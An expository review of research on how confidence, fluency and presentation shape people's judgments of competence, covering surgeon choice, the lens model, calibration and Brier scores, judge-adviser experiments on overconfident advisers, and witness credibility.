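# Confidence, fluency and presentation as misleading cues of competence

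## How can someone judge competence without being able to judge the work?

People regularly depend on others who know more than they do. Patients depend on doctors, clients on lawyers, and jurors on expert witnesses, and many people now take all these kinds of questions to AI systems. They usually cannot check the advice themselves, since anyone who could would have much less need of it. Instead, they have to infer competence from what they can observe, such as a diploma, a record of past results, a sure tone or a smooth explanation. Psychologists call these observable features *cues*. Research on confidence, fluency and presentation examines how heavily people rely on such cues and whether that reliance is justified.

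### A patient and two surgeons

Suppose a patient needs a coronary bypass, an operation that leads blood around a blocked artery of the heart, and must choose between two surgeons. One way to choose would be to check the surgeons' work, which other surgeons can do. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study in which twenty American surgeons each submitted a video of a weight-loss operation. At least ten peers analysed the videos, and the patients of surgeons with higher skill scores had lower rates of complications and death. A patient would probably learn very little about the surgeons' skill from the same videos.

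The patient could instead look at the surgeon's track record of how earlier patients fared, adjusted for how ill they were. Without that, the patient can use surface cues, such as how the surgeon comes across in the consulting room or what other patients say about the experience. *Assessing Patient Satisfaction Following Otoplasty* found that among 124 online reviewers of ear surgery who explained their choice of surgeon, 34% named a good first consultation and 25% named the surgeon's credentials.

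Pennsylvania publishes "report cards" showing whether a heart surgeon's patients died more or less often than their condition would predict, and patients give surgeons star ratings on the website Vitals. Li, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, analysed more than 10,000 bypass operations in the state from 2008 to 2017. An average rating of four stars or more raised the chance that a patient would choose a surgeon by 0.69 percentage points, or 22% of the baseline. A better-than-expected mortality score had no detectable effect. Surgeons with such a score performed only 6% of the operations, so the estimate for report cards is imprecise, but even the top of its margin of error is smaller than the effect of the stars.

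Li and colleagues could not tell which patients had read the star ratings or the report cards. They attribute their result partly to convenience, because a web search for a surgeon brings up star ratings, whereas a patient has to know that the report card exists, download it and work out what the scores mean. Star ratings also cover things that report cards leave out, such as whether the staff are friendly. In the written comments, words like "wait" and "insurance" were among the strongest predictors of the rating.

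Studies disagree on whether online star ratings track surgical skill. Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, looked up 614 heart surgeons in five American states and found a correlation of −0.06 between average rating and risk-adjusted mortality, too small to distinguish from zero. The typical surgeon had four reviews. Lu and Rui (2018), in *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?*, studied bypass surgery in Florida and reached the opposite conclusion. Their working-paper abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Can we trust online physicians' ratings?* (2014), reports that five-star surgeons performed significantly better and attracted sicker patients. If the official risk adjustment doesn't fully account for how much sicker those patients were, a plain correlation will understate how well ratings track skill.

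Medical training does not remove the difficulty of judging a surgeon's competence. The primary care doctors in *Factors Associated With Primary Care Physician Decision-making When Making Medication Recommendations* said they judged surgeons' quality from anecdotal interactions because they lacked better data, although a surgeon's reputation correlates poorly with measured quality.

### The lens model

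The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the standard way of describing such judgments from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) sets out its modern form. In the model, cues sit like a lens between the judge and a quality the judge cannot observe, here the surgeon's skill. The quality gives rise to the cues, but other causes affect them too. A calm manner, for example, may come from long practice or from temperament. The judge sees only the cues and combines them into a verdict.

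*Cue validity* measures how well a cue predicts the hidden quality in a given setting, and *cue use* measures how strongly the judge's verdicts follow the cue. The judge's accuracy, which Brunswik called achievement, is the correlation between verdicts and the true quality. In an early application from 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

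A formula from the 1960s, the lens model equation, splits accuracy into parts. Leaving out a term for anything the judge picks up beyond a simple weighted sum of the cues, it reads

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Rₑ is how well the best possible weighting of the cues predicts the quality. Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies their own weighting, and G is how closely the two weightings' predictions agree. If Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.9, a judge with badly chosen weights, say G = 0.5, has an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. The right weights (G = 1) would double that to 0.54. If the judge were also perfectly consistent, accuracy would reach 0.6, the most that these cues allow.

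A cue misleads when the judge uses it more heavily than its validity warrants. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive. *Consumer Evaluations* (2012) describes a test in which 98 education students each tasted one of three peanut butters without knowing the brand, then rated its overall quality and nine attributes. Their quality ratings had no significant correlation with the actual quality of the brands, and the attributes that swayed them were not the ones that went with it. Cues also overlap. Somebody who sounds sure may well speak fluently too, and a judge who treats the sure tone and the fluent speech as separate pieces of evidence counts much of the same evidence twice. (A message that is easy to take in provides a further cue, the feeling of ease itself, which psychologists call processing fluency.)

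### Confidence as a cue

Confidence is how certain a source is, or appears to be, that an answer is right. Many listeners follow the *confidence heuristic*, a rule of thumb that the more confident source knows more and is more often right. How well this rule works depends on how confidence relates to accuracy. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) show that this relation has two separate aspects.

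*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated adviser is right about 70% of the time when claiming 70% confidence. *Overconfidence* is stated confidence that exceeds accuracy. An adviser who claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Resolution* is how well an adviser's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

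An adviser can do well on calibration and badly on resolution, or the reverse. Fleming and Lau imagine a person, here called Ann, who gets 60% of a set of general-knowledge questions right. She puts 90% confidence on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, but her confidence is always higher on right answers than on wrong ones. We can add a second person, Ben, who also gets 60% right but says "60%" every time, so his calibration is perfect and his resolution is zero.

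The Brier score, a common measure of probability judgments, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It breaks down into

score = O + C − R

where O depends only on the share of right answers (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both advisers), C is the penalty for poor calibration and R the credit for resolution. Ann scores 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262. Ben scores 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24, which is slightly better. A listener might still prefer Ann. Someone who had seen enough of her answers marked would know that "80%" from Ann means "wrong", while nothing in Ben's statements helps anyone decide which of his answers to accept. A stranger who took Ann's numbers at face value, on the other hand, would accept every one of her mistakes.

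Calibration and resolution describe a single source over many answers, but a patient comparing two unfamiliar surgeons needs to know whether the surer one tends to be more competent. That depends on who else in the population sounds sure.

### When the incompetent learn to sound sure

A confident tone is an imperfect cue to competence, but it is still informative. In an invented example, 50 of 100 advisers are competent. Of the competent advisers, 80% sound sure, which makes 40 people. Of the incompetent ones, 40% sound sure, which makes 20. So 40 of the 60 advisers who sound sure are competent, a probability of 2/3. Of the 40 who sound unsure, only 10 are competent, a probability of 1/4.

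Suppose the incompetent advisers now take lessons in public speaking. Once 60% of them sound sure, an adviser who sounds sure is competent with probability 4/7, or about 57%. Once 80% do, 40 competent and 40 incompetent advisers sound sure, and the probability is 1/2, the same as before the adviser spoke. Competent advisers sound sure as often as they did before, but the cue is now useless because incompetent advisers sound sure just as often. A listener who still takes a sure tone to mean a 2/3 chance of competence is relying on it more than its validity warrants.

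A cue can remain useful even when people try to fake it, if producing it is harder for incompetent people than for competent ones. The economist Michael Spence built a theory of job-market signals on this condition in 1973. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applied the theory to Freelancer.com, a website where programmers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. Before language models such as ChatGPT came into wide use, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted completion.

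Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around April 2023, when it gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a tailored proposal at one click. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers turned to the site's reputation score, which summarises past work. Within a month or so, they had noticed that tailoring had lost validity as a cue and relied on it less.

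The harm from losing this signal is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where proposals reveal nothing about ability, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the months after the launch. Clear writing may also be useful even when it isn't a strong sign of ability. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports a field experiment in which jobseekers who received software help with their writing found work more often, and employers rated them no differently from other hires. If good writing were a strong sign of good work, employers should have rated the workers who had help lower. The paper's proposed explanation is that clear writing makes it easier for employers to reach a decision.

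### Goldman's novice and two experts

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the novice/expert problem. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave it the form that most later work starts from. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other, has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough to use, and must decide whom to believe. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought that the novice could sometimes do better, and examined five kinds of evidence:

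- the arguments the two experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

A novice mostly can't judge an argument's premises or how well they support its conclusion, but can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, Goldman allows the novice to infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. In Brunswik's terms, the performance is a cue. Goldman also considers quick and smooth replies, since they may show that a speaker has thought the objections through beforehand. But he calls them "problematic indicators", because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply this way without having the knowledge. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially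 poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in adversarial courts. Incompetent experts there have both the motive and the means to close the gap between 40% and 80%.

Agreement among experts does not always add evidence for a claim. If a guru's disciples repeat whatever he says, they will agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement adds nothing to his own opinion, however many of them there are. Another person's agreement is further evidence only if that person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false.

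Goldman puts most hope in track records. A novice in 2001 cannot tell whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Likewise, a car owner who could not diagnose a fault can tell whether the car runs after the repair. Repeated successes justify trust in the expert, and to some extent in those whom the expert trains or vouches for. Goldman admits that novices often cannot check the record, as when jurors hear rival witnesses, and calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

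Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks even this is too hopeful. Smooth rebuttals show familiarity with the issue and rhetorical skill, and Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Telling healthy agreement from groupthink takes knowledge of the field. Track records are least helpful when people most need them, because in lasting disputes, such as the one over climate change, the two sides disagree about the record itself. Levy accepts that people do use Goldman's criteria and often gain knowledge that way. But he argues that the criteria only extend trust from sources a person already relies on to new ones, so someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will apply them and stay wrong.

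The objection is strongest for public controversies with organised opponents. Levy concedes that a better repair record is a sound reason to prefer one mechanic to another. Choosing a heart surgeon seems closer to that case, since deaths are easy to count and a public body counts them. But patients cannot check the adjustment for how ill each surgeon's patients were, so they have to trust the agency that made it, much as Levy describes. For patients who do trust it, the report card is still a more direct guide to survival than star ratings, yet Pennsylvania's patients made almost no visible use of it.

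## Do people believe a confident adviser more than a cautious one?

A surgeon who sounds sure may also be more skilled, so a patient who prefers that surgeon could be responding to the confidence or the skill. To isolate the effect of confidence, an experiment has to compare advisers who are right equally often but differ in how sure they sound. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments that made this comparison by having college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers.

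### Two advisers and 24 stocks

Both advisers stated how likely each of a series of stocks was to rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the extreme adviser was overconfident. *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, a press statement from Stone's employer, Wake Forest University, reports that there were 24 stocks and that both advisers were right about the same number of them.

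Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. Two thirds said they would rather hire that adviser, and most thought the extreme adviser knew more. In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct calls students believed each adviser had made, although both had made the same number. These beliefs about knowledge and correct calls were related to which adviser the students preferred.

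Price and Stone built a quantitative model that assumes people use the confidence heuristic, and it reproduces the basic pattern of preferences. They chose that name without knowing that two other researchers had already used it for a closely related idea.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, cite Keren and Teigen's suggestion that people like extreme probabilities because they draw a sharper contrast between the options. This may explain part of the preference for confident advisers. If the only question is whether a stock will go up or down, an adviser who wants to stand out has to move away from 50%. A client might hire the adviser with the more extreme forecasts for giving a clearer answer, but that would not explain why students also overestimated how often this adviser had been right.

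### What the confident adviser's numbers cost

Suppose that 60% of a set of stocks rise. A cautious adviser says "60%" about every stock, and a confident adviser says "90%" about every stock. Both are predicting a rise each time, so both are right about 60% of the stocks. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the cautious adviser gets

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

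and the confident adviser gets

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.

Someone who knew nothing about stocks and said "50%" every time would score 0.25. The confident adviser does worse, because a forecast of "90%" carries 81 times the penalty when the stock falls as when it rises.

A client who only wants to know whether a stock is more likely to rise or fall is no worse off hiring the confident adviser. But a client who acts on the adviser's stated probability can lose money. For example, suppose a contract costs £75 and pays £100 if a stock rises, and the true chance of a rise is 60%. A client who believes the cautious adviser's estimate of 60% values the contract at £60 and declines it, while one who believes the confident adviser's estimate of 90% values it at £90, buys it, and loses £15 on average.

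The confident adviser is tempting because a client who takes both advisers at their word expects the confident one to be right 90% of the time. That would give a Brier score of 0.09, which is lower, and therefore better, than the cautious adviser's 0.24. But the "90%" forecasts would beat the "60%" forecasts only if more than 75% of the stocks rose. The choice between the advisers therefore depends on how often their predictions come true, and the confidence heuristic leads people to misjudge this.

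The students in Price and Stone's study had some information about the advisers' accuracy. Sah and colleagues suspect that the students found it hard work to compare this with the advisers' stated confidence, so they relied on confidence alone. People judge confident advisers more harshly when errors are easy to see. The students' choice was also hypothetical, with no money at stake.

### When caution looks more expert

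One third of the students did not choose the extreme adviser, and later research has looked at who resists and when. In Price and Stone's own third experiment, students with a high "need for cognition" (those who enjoy thinking and do a lot of it) surprisingly seemed to prefer the extreme adviser more than other students did. So did students who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found nearly the opposite. In their studies of financial advice, product performance and sports results, reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation itself looked highly certain. The two results may differ because a person can enjoy thinking without being inclined to question a first impression. Reflective thinkers may also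 ask whether anyone could be so sure of the answer. They would then trust an adviser less for being nearly certain about next year's share price, but not for being nearly certain about something predictable.

Palmeira and Heath also found that people take variation in confidence as a sign of expertise. An adviser who was less confident on average could seem more expert if their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. This is partly reasonable, because an adviser whose confidence never varies has no resolution, meaning that their confidence doesn't distinguish the predictions that turn out right from those that turn out wrong, but confidence can also vary at random.

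People do not seem to dislike honest statements of uncertainty. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Woo, 2025), reviews 2018 experiments in which Gaertig and Simmons asked people to predict sports results and stock prices. Participants did not mind advice that gave a range of outcomes or used cautious wording such as "more likely", and they were more interested in consulting the uncertain adviser again. The thesis also cites research in which investors found financial forecasts more credible as ranges than as single figures.

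These findings limit the confidence heuristic but do not refute it. An adviser who says a match could go either way may know a lot about both teams, and listeners can apparently recognise this. Listeners are easier to mislead when they cannot tell how much certainty the subject allows.

### Why following the surer person can make sense

Price and Stone held accuracy constant, so there was no reason to follow the more confident adviser. Outside the laboratory, though, people often sound sure because they have better information. Thomas and McFadyen (1995) used this to build a theoretical defence of the confidence heuristic, which Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) later summarised and tested in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*.

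Pulford and colleagues illustrate the argument with two friends choosing between two restaurants. Both would enjoy the same restaurant more, but they would rather eat together at the worse one than eat apart. One friend has heard reliable reports about the restaurants, and the other knows nothing about them. The informed friend will probably state a preference more firmly, and the other does well to go along with it, even without hearing the reasons.

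In Thomas and McFadyen's model, two people who want the same outcome exchange information efficiently and reach the best joint decision when two conditions hold. Speakers must express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, which Thomas and McFadyen described as a social norm, and listeners must find confident statements more persuasive than tentative ones.

To see what the pair gains, suppose that the informed friend's evidence picks out the better restaurant 90% of the time and that the other friend is guessing. If they follow whoever is surer, they end up at the better restaurant 90% of the time. If they ignore confidence and toss a coin whenever they disagree, they get there only 70% of the time. (They start out agreeing on the better restaurant in 45% of cases, and the coin picks it in half of the 50% of cases where they disagree.)

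The argument depends on shared interests, which remove the motive to bluff. If the uninformed friend pretends to be sure, both friends are more likely to get a worse meal. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last another five years as a case where the model doesn't apply. The dealer gains from the sale whether or not the car lasts. A buyer may reasonably believe that the dealer knows more about the car and still give the dealer's confidence no weight.

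Confidence can also matter less when a person can explain why an answer is right, because a listener can judge the explanation and pay less attention to the tone. In groups solving problems of this kind, someone who knows the answer can sometimes persuade the others without sounding especially sure. Thomas and McFadyen expected the confidence heuristic to matter most when information is hard to put into words, so that only the speaker's manner conveys how strong it is.

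### Testing the argument with faces and shapes

Pulford and colleagues designed three experiments to match these conditions. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a likeness of the suspect, made with software that British police use, and could not see their partner's. In each pair, one student's likeness closely resembled one photograph, the target, and the other student's resembled none. The pair could talk for two minutes, and then each student chose a face. If both chose the target, each earned 40p. If they agreed on a wrong face, each earned 20p, and if they disagreed, they earned nothing.

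In an earlier pilot study, people working alone chose the target 73% of the time with the good likeness and 7% of the time with the poor one. After talking to a better-informed partner, students with the poor likeness chose it 60% of the time. Their partners chose it 66% of the time, slightly below the 73% for people working alone with the good likeness, so the students with weaker evidence sometimes persuaded their better-informed partners.

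Pulford and colleagues counted agreement on the target face as a success for the better-informed student, and agreement on any other face as a success for the worse-informed student. By this measure, the better-informed student persuaded the partner in 61% of trials and the worse-informed student did so in 32%. The second figure probably overstates how often the worse-informed student persuaded the partner. In the pilot trials, people with the good likeness chose a wrong face about a quarter of the time without anyone to mislead them, so some of the agreements on a wrong face must have started with the better-informed student's own mistake.

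Many pairs spent their two minutes comparing ears and eyebrows, which left less room for statements of confidence. Pulford and colleagues therefore gave the 82 students in their second experiment a task with less to discuss. The students had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. They did not know that the two members of each pair had slightly different targets. One target was close in size to one of the options, and the other was midway between the two.

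| | Faces | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence with strong evidence | 70% | 84% |
| Average confidence with weak evidence | 57% | 68% |
| Pair agreed on the answer the strong evidence supported | 61% | 86% |
| Pair agreed on another answer | 32% | 8% |
| Pair disagreed | 7% | 6% |

Pulford and colleagues conclude that people rely more on confidence when they have fewer reasons to exchange. The much higher agreement with shapes fits that conclusion, but shapes are also easier to guess. In the pilot studies, people with weak evidence who worked alone chose the right shape 53% of the time and the right face 7% of the time. Conversation closed about 80% of the gap between weak and strong evidence for faces and at least 87% for shapes, so the difference between the tasks is smaller than it looks in the table.

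The third experiment used shapes again and compared face-to-face conversation with instant messaging. Pulford and colleagues expected pairs to do better in person, where they could use facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice, but found no significant difference. In 85% of trials across both conditions, pairs agreed on the answer that the strong evidence supported.

In many of these conversations, neither student said how confident they were. One student would type or say a letter, the other would repeat it, and they would move on. The better-informed students suggested an answer first in 73% of trials. Students who often suggested an answer first were more persuasive, with correlations of 0.40 when their evidence was strong and 0.43 when it was weak. Speaking first without offering an answer, often by asking a question such as "So which one do you think?", made no clear difference.

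A quick answer is a valid sign of strong evidence in this setting, since people with weak evidence tended to hold back, but it is also easy to imitate. The third experiment found that students with weak evidence were more persuasive if they had dominant personalities or were less open to experience, even though the pairs had every reason to cooperate. Personality had no such effect among students with strong evidence.

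The experiments support Thomas and McFadyen's argument. The better-informed student usually prevailed in these pairs, but the results don't show how much of that student's influence came from confidence. Pulford and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence and let confidence vary with it, so the better-informed students may have persuaded their partners partly by describing a closer match, especially with faces. The students also rated their confidence only after the discussion, when agreement could already have raised it.

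### Advisers whose confidence tracks their accuracy

Many of the other experiments on confidence and persuasion are *judge-adviser experiments*, in which one person, the judge, answers a question with advice from another, the adviser. The judge usually answers first, then receives the advice and may revise the answer. For numerical answers, researchers measure influence by the *weight of advice*, which is the distance the judge moves divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. A judge who guesses that someone weighs 150 pounds, hears "170" and settles on 160 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

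People generally move their answers only 20% to 40% of the way towards an adviser's, according to Woo's review, although averaging the two answers would usually be more accurate. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. An adviser's confidence might therefore make people's answers more accurate just by leading them to give the advice more weight.

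In Sniezek and Buckley's 1995 experiment, judges who had already given an answer followed the most confident adviser 63% of the time, while judges who had only the advice to go on did so 90% of the time. Sniezek and Van Swol also found confident advisers more persuasive in a 2001 study where judges received no feedback on the advisers' accuracy. Van Swol and Sniezek later compared five possible influences on whether a judge adopted an adviser's answer, including the adviser's accuracy and the judge's trust in the adviser, and found that only the adviser's confidence predicted it.

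These results show that judges use confidence as a cue. Sah and colleagues explain why Sniezek and Van Swol's experiments cannot show that the cue misleads. The advisers were real participants who expressed their own confidence, and the more confident ones tended to be more accurate. Advisers earned a reward when the judge was right, so they had no reason to exaggerate, and the judges knew this. Following the more confident adviser may therefore have been a judge's best strategy.

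An adviser who knows the answer is likely to sound sure, reply quickly and give better reasons. If the judge then accepts the advice, an observer cannot tell which of these persuaded the judge. Price and Stone avoided this problem by inventing the advisers and setting their confidence independently of their accuracy.

Even among real advisers with no motive to exaggerate, confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Woo reports that Van Swol and Sniezek's advisers were, on average, about 10 percentage points more confident than they were accurate. If every adviser overstated by the same amount, a judge could still find the more accurate one by choosing the most confident. But people often misjudge who knows more. In a study by Soll and Larrick that Woo describes, pairs of participants tried to identify the more accurate member of the pair. They were right 50% of the time but were, on average,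 74% certain of their choice.

Research is mixed on which types of question make an adviser's confidence most influential. Pulford and colleagues expected confidence to matter most when reasons are hard to put into words. According to Woo, Van Swol found in 2011 that confidence influenced judges more on questions with an objectively correct answer than on matters of taste. Both claims can be true, because a question may have a correct answer that is hard to argue for. The comparison of shapes was one such question, and a hard factual question is another for a judge who knows nothing about the subject. On a matter of taste, a judge may see no reason to think the adviser knows better, however sure the adviser sounds.

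Advisers outside these experiments often have interests of their own. Sah and colleagues point out that many professionals earn money when clients buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Woo reviews evidence that advisers inflate their confidence when they are more motivated to persuade. In a study by Hertz and colleagues, participants competed with another adviser for influence over a client, and became more overconfident after the client chose their rival. Listeners then cannot rely on Thomas and McFadyen's norm, because the advisers most eager for influence have the most reason to break it.

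### Overconfidence and status in groups

Some people overstate their ability without intending to deceive anyone. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, studied people who wrongly believe they are better than others. This kind of overconfidence concerns a person's standing relative to others, so it differs from that of an adviser who says "90%" and is right 60% of the time. It can have a similar effect on an audience, though, because people who sincerely believe in their ability tend to act confidently.

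Psychologists had mostly explained overconfidence by the wish to maintain self-esteem. Anderson and colleagues proposed that it also brings social rewards. In the first three of their six studies, overconfident people attained higher status, both in groups that met briefly and in longer-lasting ones. The studies included experiments and observations of existing groups.

The fourth study used Brunswik's lens model to find out how this happens. Overconfidence led people to behave in a characteristic way that made them appear competent to others. A mistaken belief in one's ability can therefore produce the same kind of cues as real ability. In the last two studies, the desire for status made people more overconfident.

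A group that grants status in this way may give its least reliable members more say. This is a bigger risk than one client hiring the wrong stock adviser, because status also affects whom the group listens to on later questions. The size of the risk depends on how long the mistaken impression lasts. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) note in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* that the 2012 findings came from settings where others were unlikely to discover a person's actual ability.

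## What happens when the confident adviser turns out to be wrong?

In many settings, an overconfident person's mistakes eventually come to light. An investor finds out what a recommended share is worth, and a lawyer can show that a witness got something wrong. If listeners hold such mistakes against a confident source, bluffing is risky, and the confidence heuristic misleads people only until an error is exposed.

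### Witnesses who make a mistake

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which students judged the testimony of fictional witnesses. Students who knew of no mistake found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones. When students learned of a mistake, the witness lost more credibility if they had been sure of the mistaken statement.

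In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness more, The Psychologist reports. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible. The mistakes were not about the accident, so participants seem to have drawn a general conclusion about how far to trust each witness's certainty.

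MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses in 2008. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. Credibility depended on whether a witness had been sure when right and unsure when wrong. The researchers concluded that people start with a *presumption of calibration*. Without other information, they assume that a source's confidence is a valid cue to accuracy, and they give up this assumption when they see evidence against it. (What they call calibration is closer to resolution.)

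Before any mistake comes to light, the presumption of calibration and the confidence heuristic lead to the same behaviour. Once listeners can see how accurate a source has been, someone using the heuristic may keep following confidence because it is easy, while someone who had only presumed calibration will change their mind.

An invented example shows why a confident mistake should cost a witness more. Suppose that half of the witnesses who sound certain are careful people, whose confident claims are right 95% of the time, and half are careless people, whose confident claims are right 55% of the time. A confident claim is then true with probability 0.75. If a witness makes one confident mistake, the odds are 45 to 5 that the witness is careless, and the probability that the next confident claim is true falls to

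0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.59.

Suppose also that every hesitant witness is right 65% of the time. A mistake by one of them then doesn't change the estimate of that witness's accuracy. The hesitant witness is therefore less believable than the confident one before the mistakes (0.65 against 0.75) and more believable afterwards (0.65 against 0.59). The car accident experiment found the same reversal.

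It can be reasonable to assume that a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when police test eyewitnesses properly, identifications made with high confidence at the first attempt are surprisingly accurate, while those made with low confidence are prone to error.

### Guessing weights with an adviser's help

The witness experiments used written cases that pointed out the mistake, and participants had nothing to gain from judging well. Sah and colleagues tested the same idea in a judge-adviser experiment with prizes for accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants divided their confidence among 14 ten-pound bands, from 90 to 230 pounds. They then saw which band an adviser favoured and how confident the adviser was, and could revise their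 estimates. The researchers said that the advisers had seen full-body pictures.

Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. The confident advisers claimed 95% confidence on average and the hesitant ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the accurate advisers always named the right band, and the inaccurate ones always missed by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every adviser named the right band without stating a confidence level, and participants received no feedback. At the end, participants rated their adviser on six qualities, such as competence and reliability, and Sah and colleagues averaged these ratings into a credibility score. A second study repeated the first half of this procedure, with similar results.

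| Adviser | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study with free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Accurate and hesitant | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Inaccurate and hesitant | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Inaccurate and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confidence lowered the credibility of inaccurate advisers in both studies. It raised the credibility of accurate advisers in the first study, but the small difference in the second could be due to chance. Participants therefore penalised overconfidence more consistently than underconfidence. Accuracy mattered much more than confidence, and participants rated even the hesitant but accurate adviser well above both inaccurate ones.

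In the first study, confidence had no significant effect on the weight of advice. Participants moved 84% of the way towards the estimates of accurate advisers, but still moved 54% of the way towards those of inaccurate ones. Even over the first five photographs, they moved about halfway towards the estimates of advisers who were wrong every time.

Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, suggest why confidence did not affect the weight of advice. Each adviser in the feedback phase was either always right or always wrong, so once participants had worked out which kind they had, they could gain nothing by also considering the adviser's confidence. Real advisers are right some of the time, so listeners have to decide which of their claims to accept.

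### When checking costs something

In their second study, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could learn how accurate the adviser was. The 377 participants, again mostly students, each saw five photographs. One group received free accuracy feedback after every photograph, and another received none. A third group could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, half of the two tickets that a perfect estimate earned.

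| Accuracy feedback | Weight of advice, confident adviser | Weight of advice, hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the difference in influence between confident and hesitant advisers was small enough to be due to chance. In the other two groups, confident advisers had significantly more influence. Participants without feedback had no way to tell accurate from inaccurate advisers and followed both equally. Sah and colleagues analysed the three groups separately, so the comparison between groups is less certain than the results within each group.

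Participants without feedback rated the confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 3.54, compared with 4.41 among participants whose feedback had confirmed that the adviser was right. But the two groups moved about equally far towards this adviser's estimates, with weights of 0.89 and 0.84. People may say they are reserving judgment about a confident adviser and still follow the advice as if the adviser had already proved reliable.

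When feedback was for sale, 44% of participants bought it at least once. Participants overall bought it an average of 0.63 times out of five when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was hesitant. The adviser's actual accuracy made no difference to how much feedback they bought. Among participants who never bought any, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for hesitant ones. Among those who bought some, it was 0.67 for confident advisers and 0.68 for hesitant ones. Participants chose whether to buy, so these two groups may have differed in other ways too.

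Not buying feedback could be sensible, since it cost at least half of what a participant could earn on a photograph and arrived after the final estimate, so it could only help with later photographs. Checking confident advisers less is harder to justify, because someone about to adopt an adviser's figure almost unchanged has a lot to lose if it is wrong. Confidence therefore gave inaccurate advisers more influence and made their errors less likely to be discovered.

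Checking also took effort for the students who judged Price and Stone's two stock advisers. Both advisers were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and the overconfident one's forecasts were only 15 percentage points more extreme. To notice the overconfidence, a student would have had to compare that adviser's average confidence with their average accuracy across all 24 stocks.

### Confidence shown by voice and posture

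The witnesses and advisers in these experiments stated their confidence in words or numbers. In groups, people more often show it by speaking first, speaking loudly and dominating the conversation. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found in 2013 that people who were overconfident in this way did not end up with lower status than people who judged themselves accurately, even after other group members had seen how they performed.

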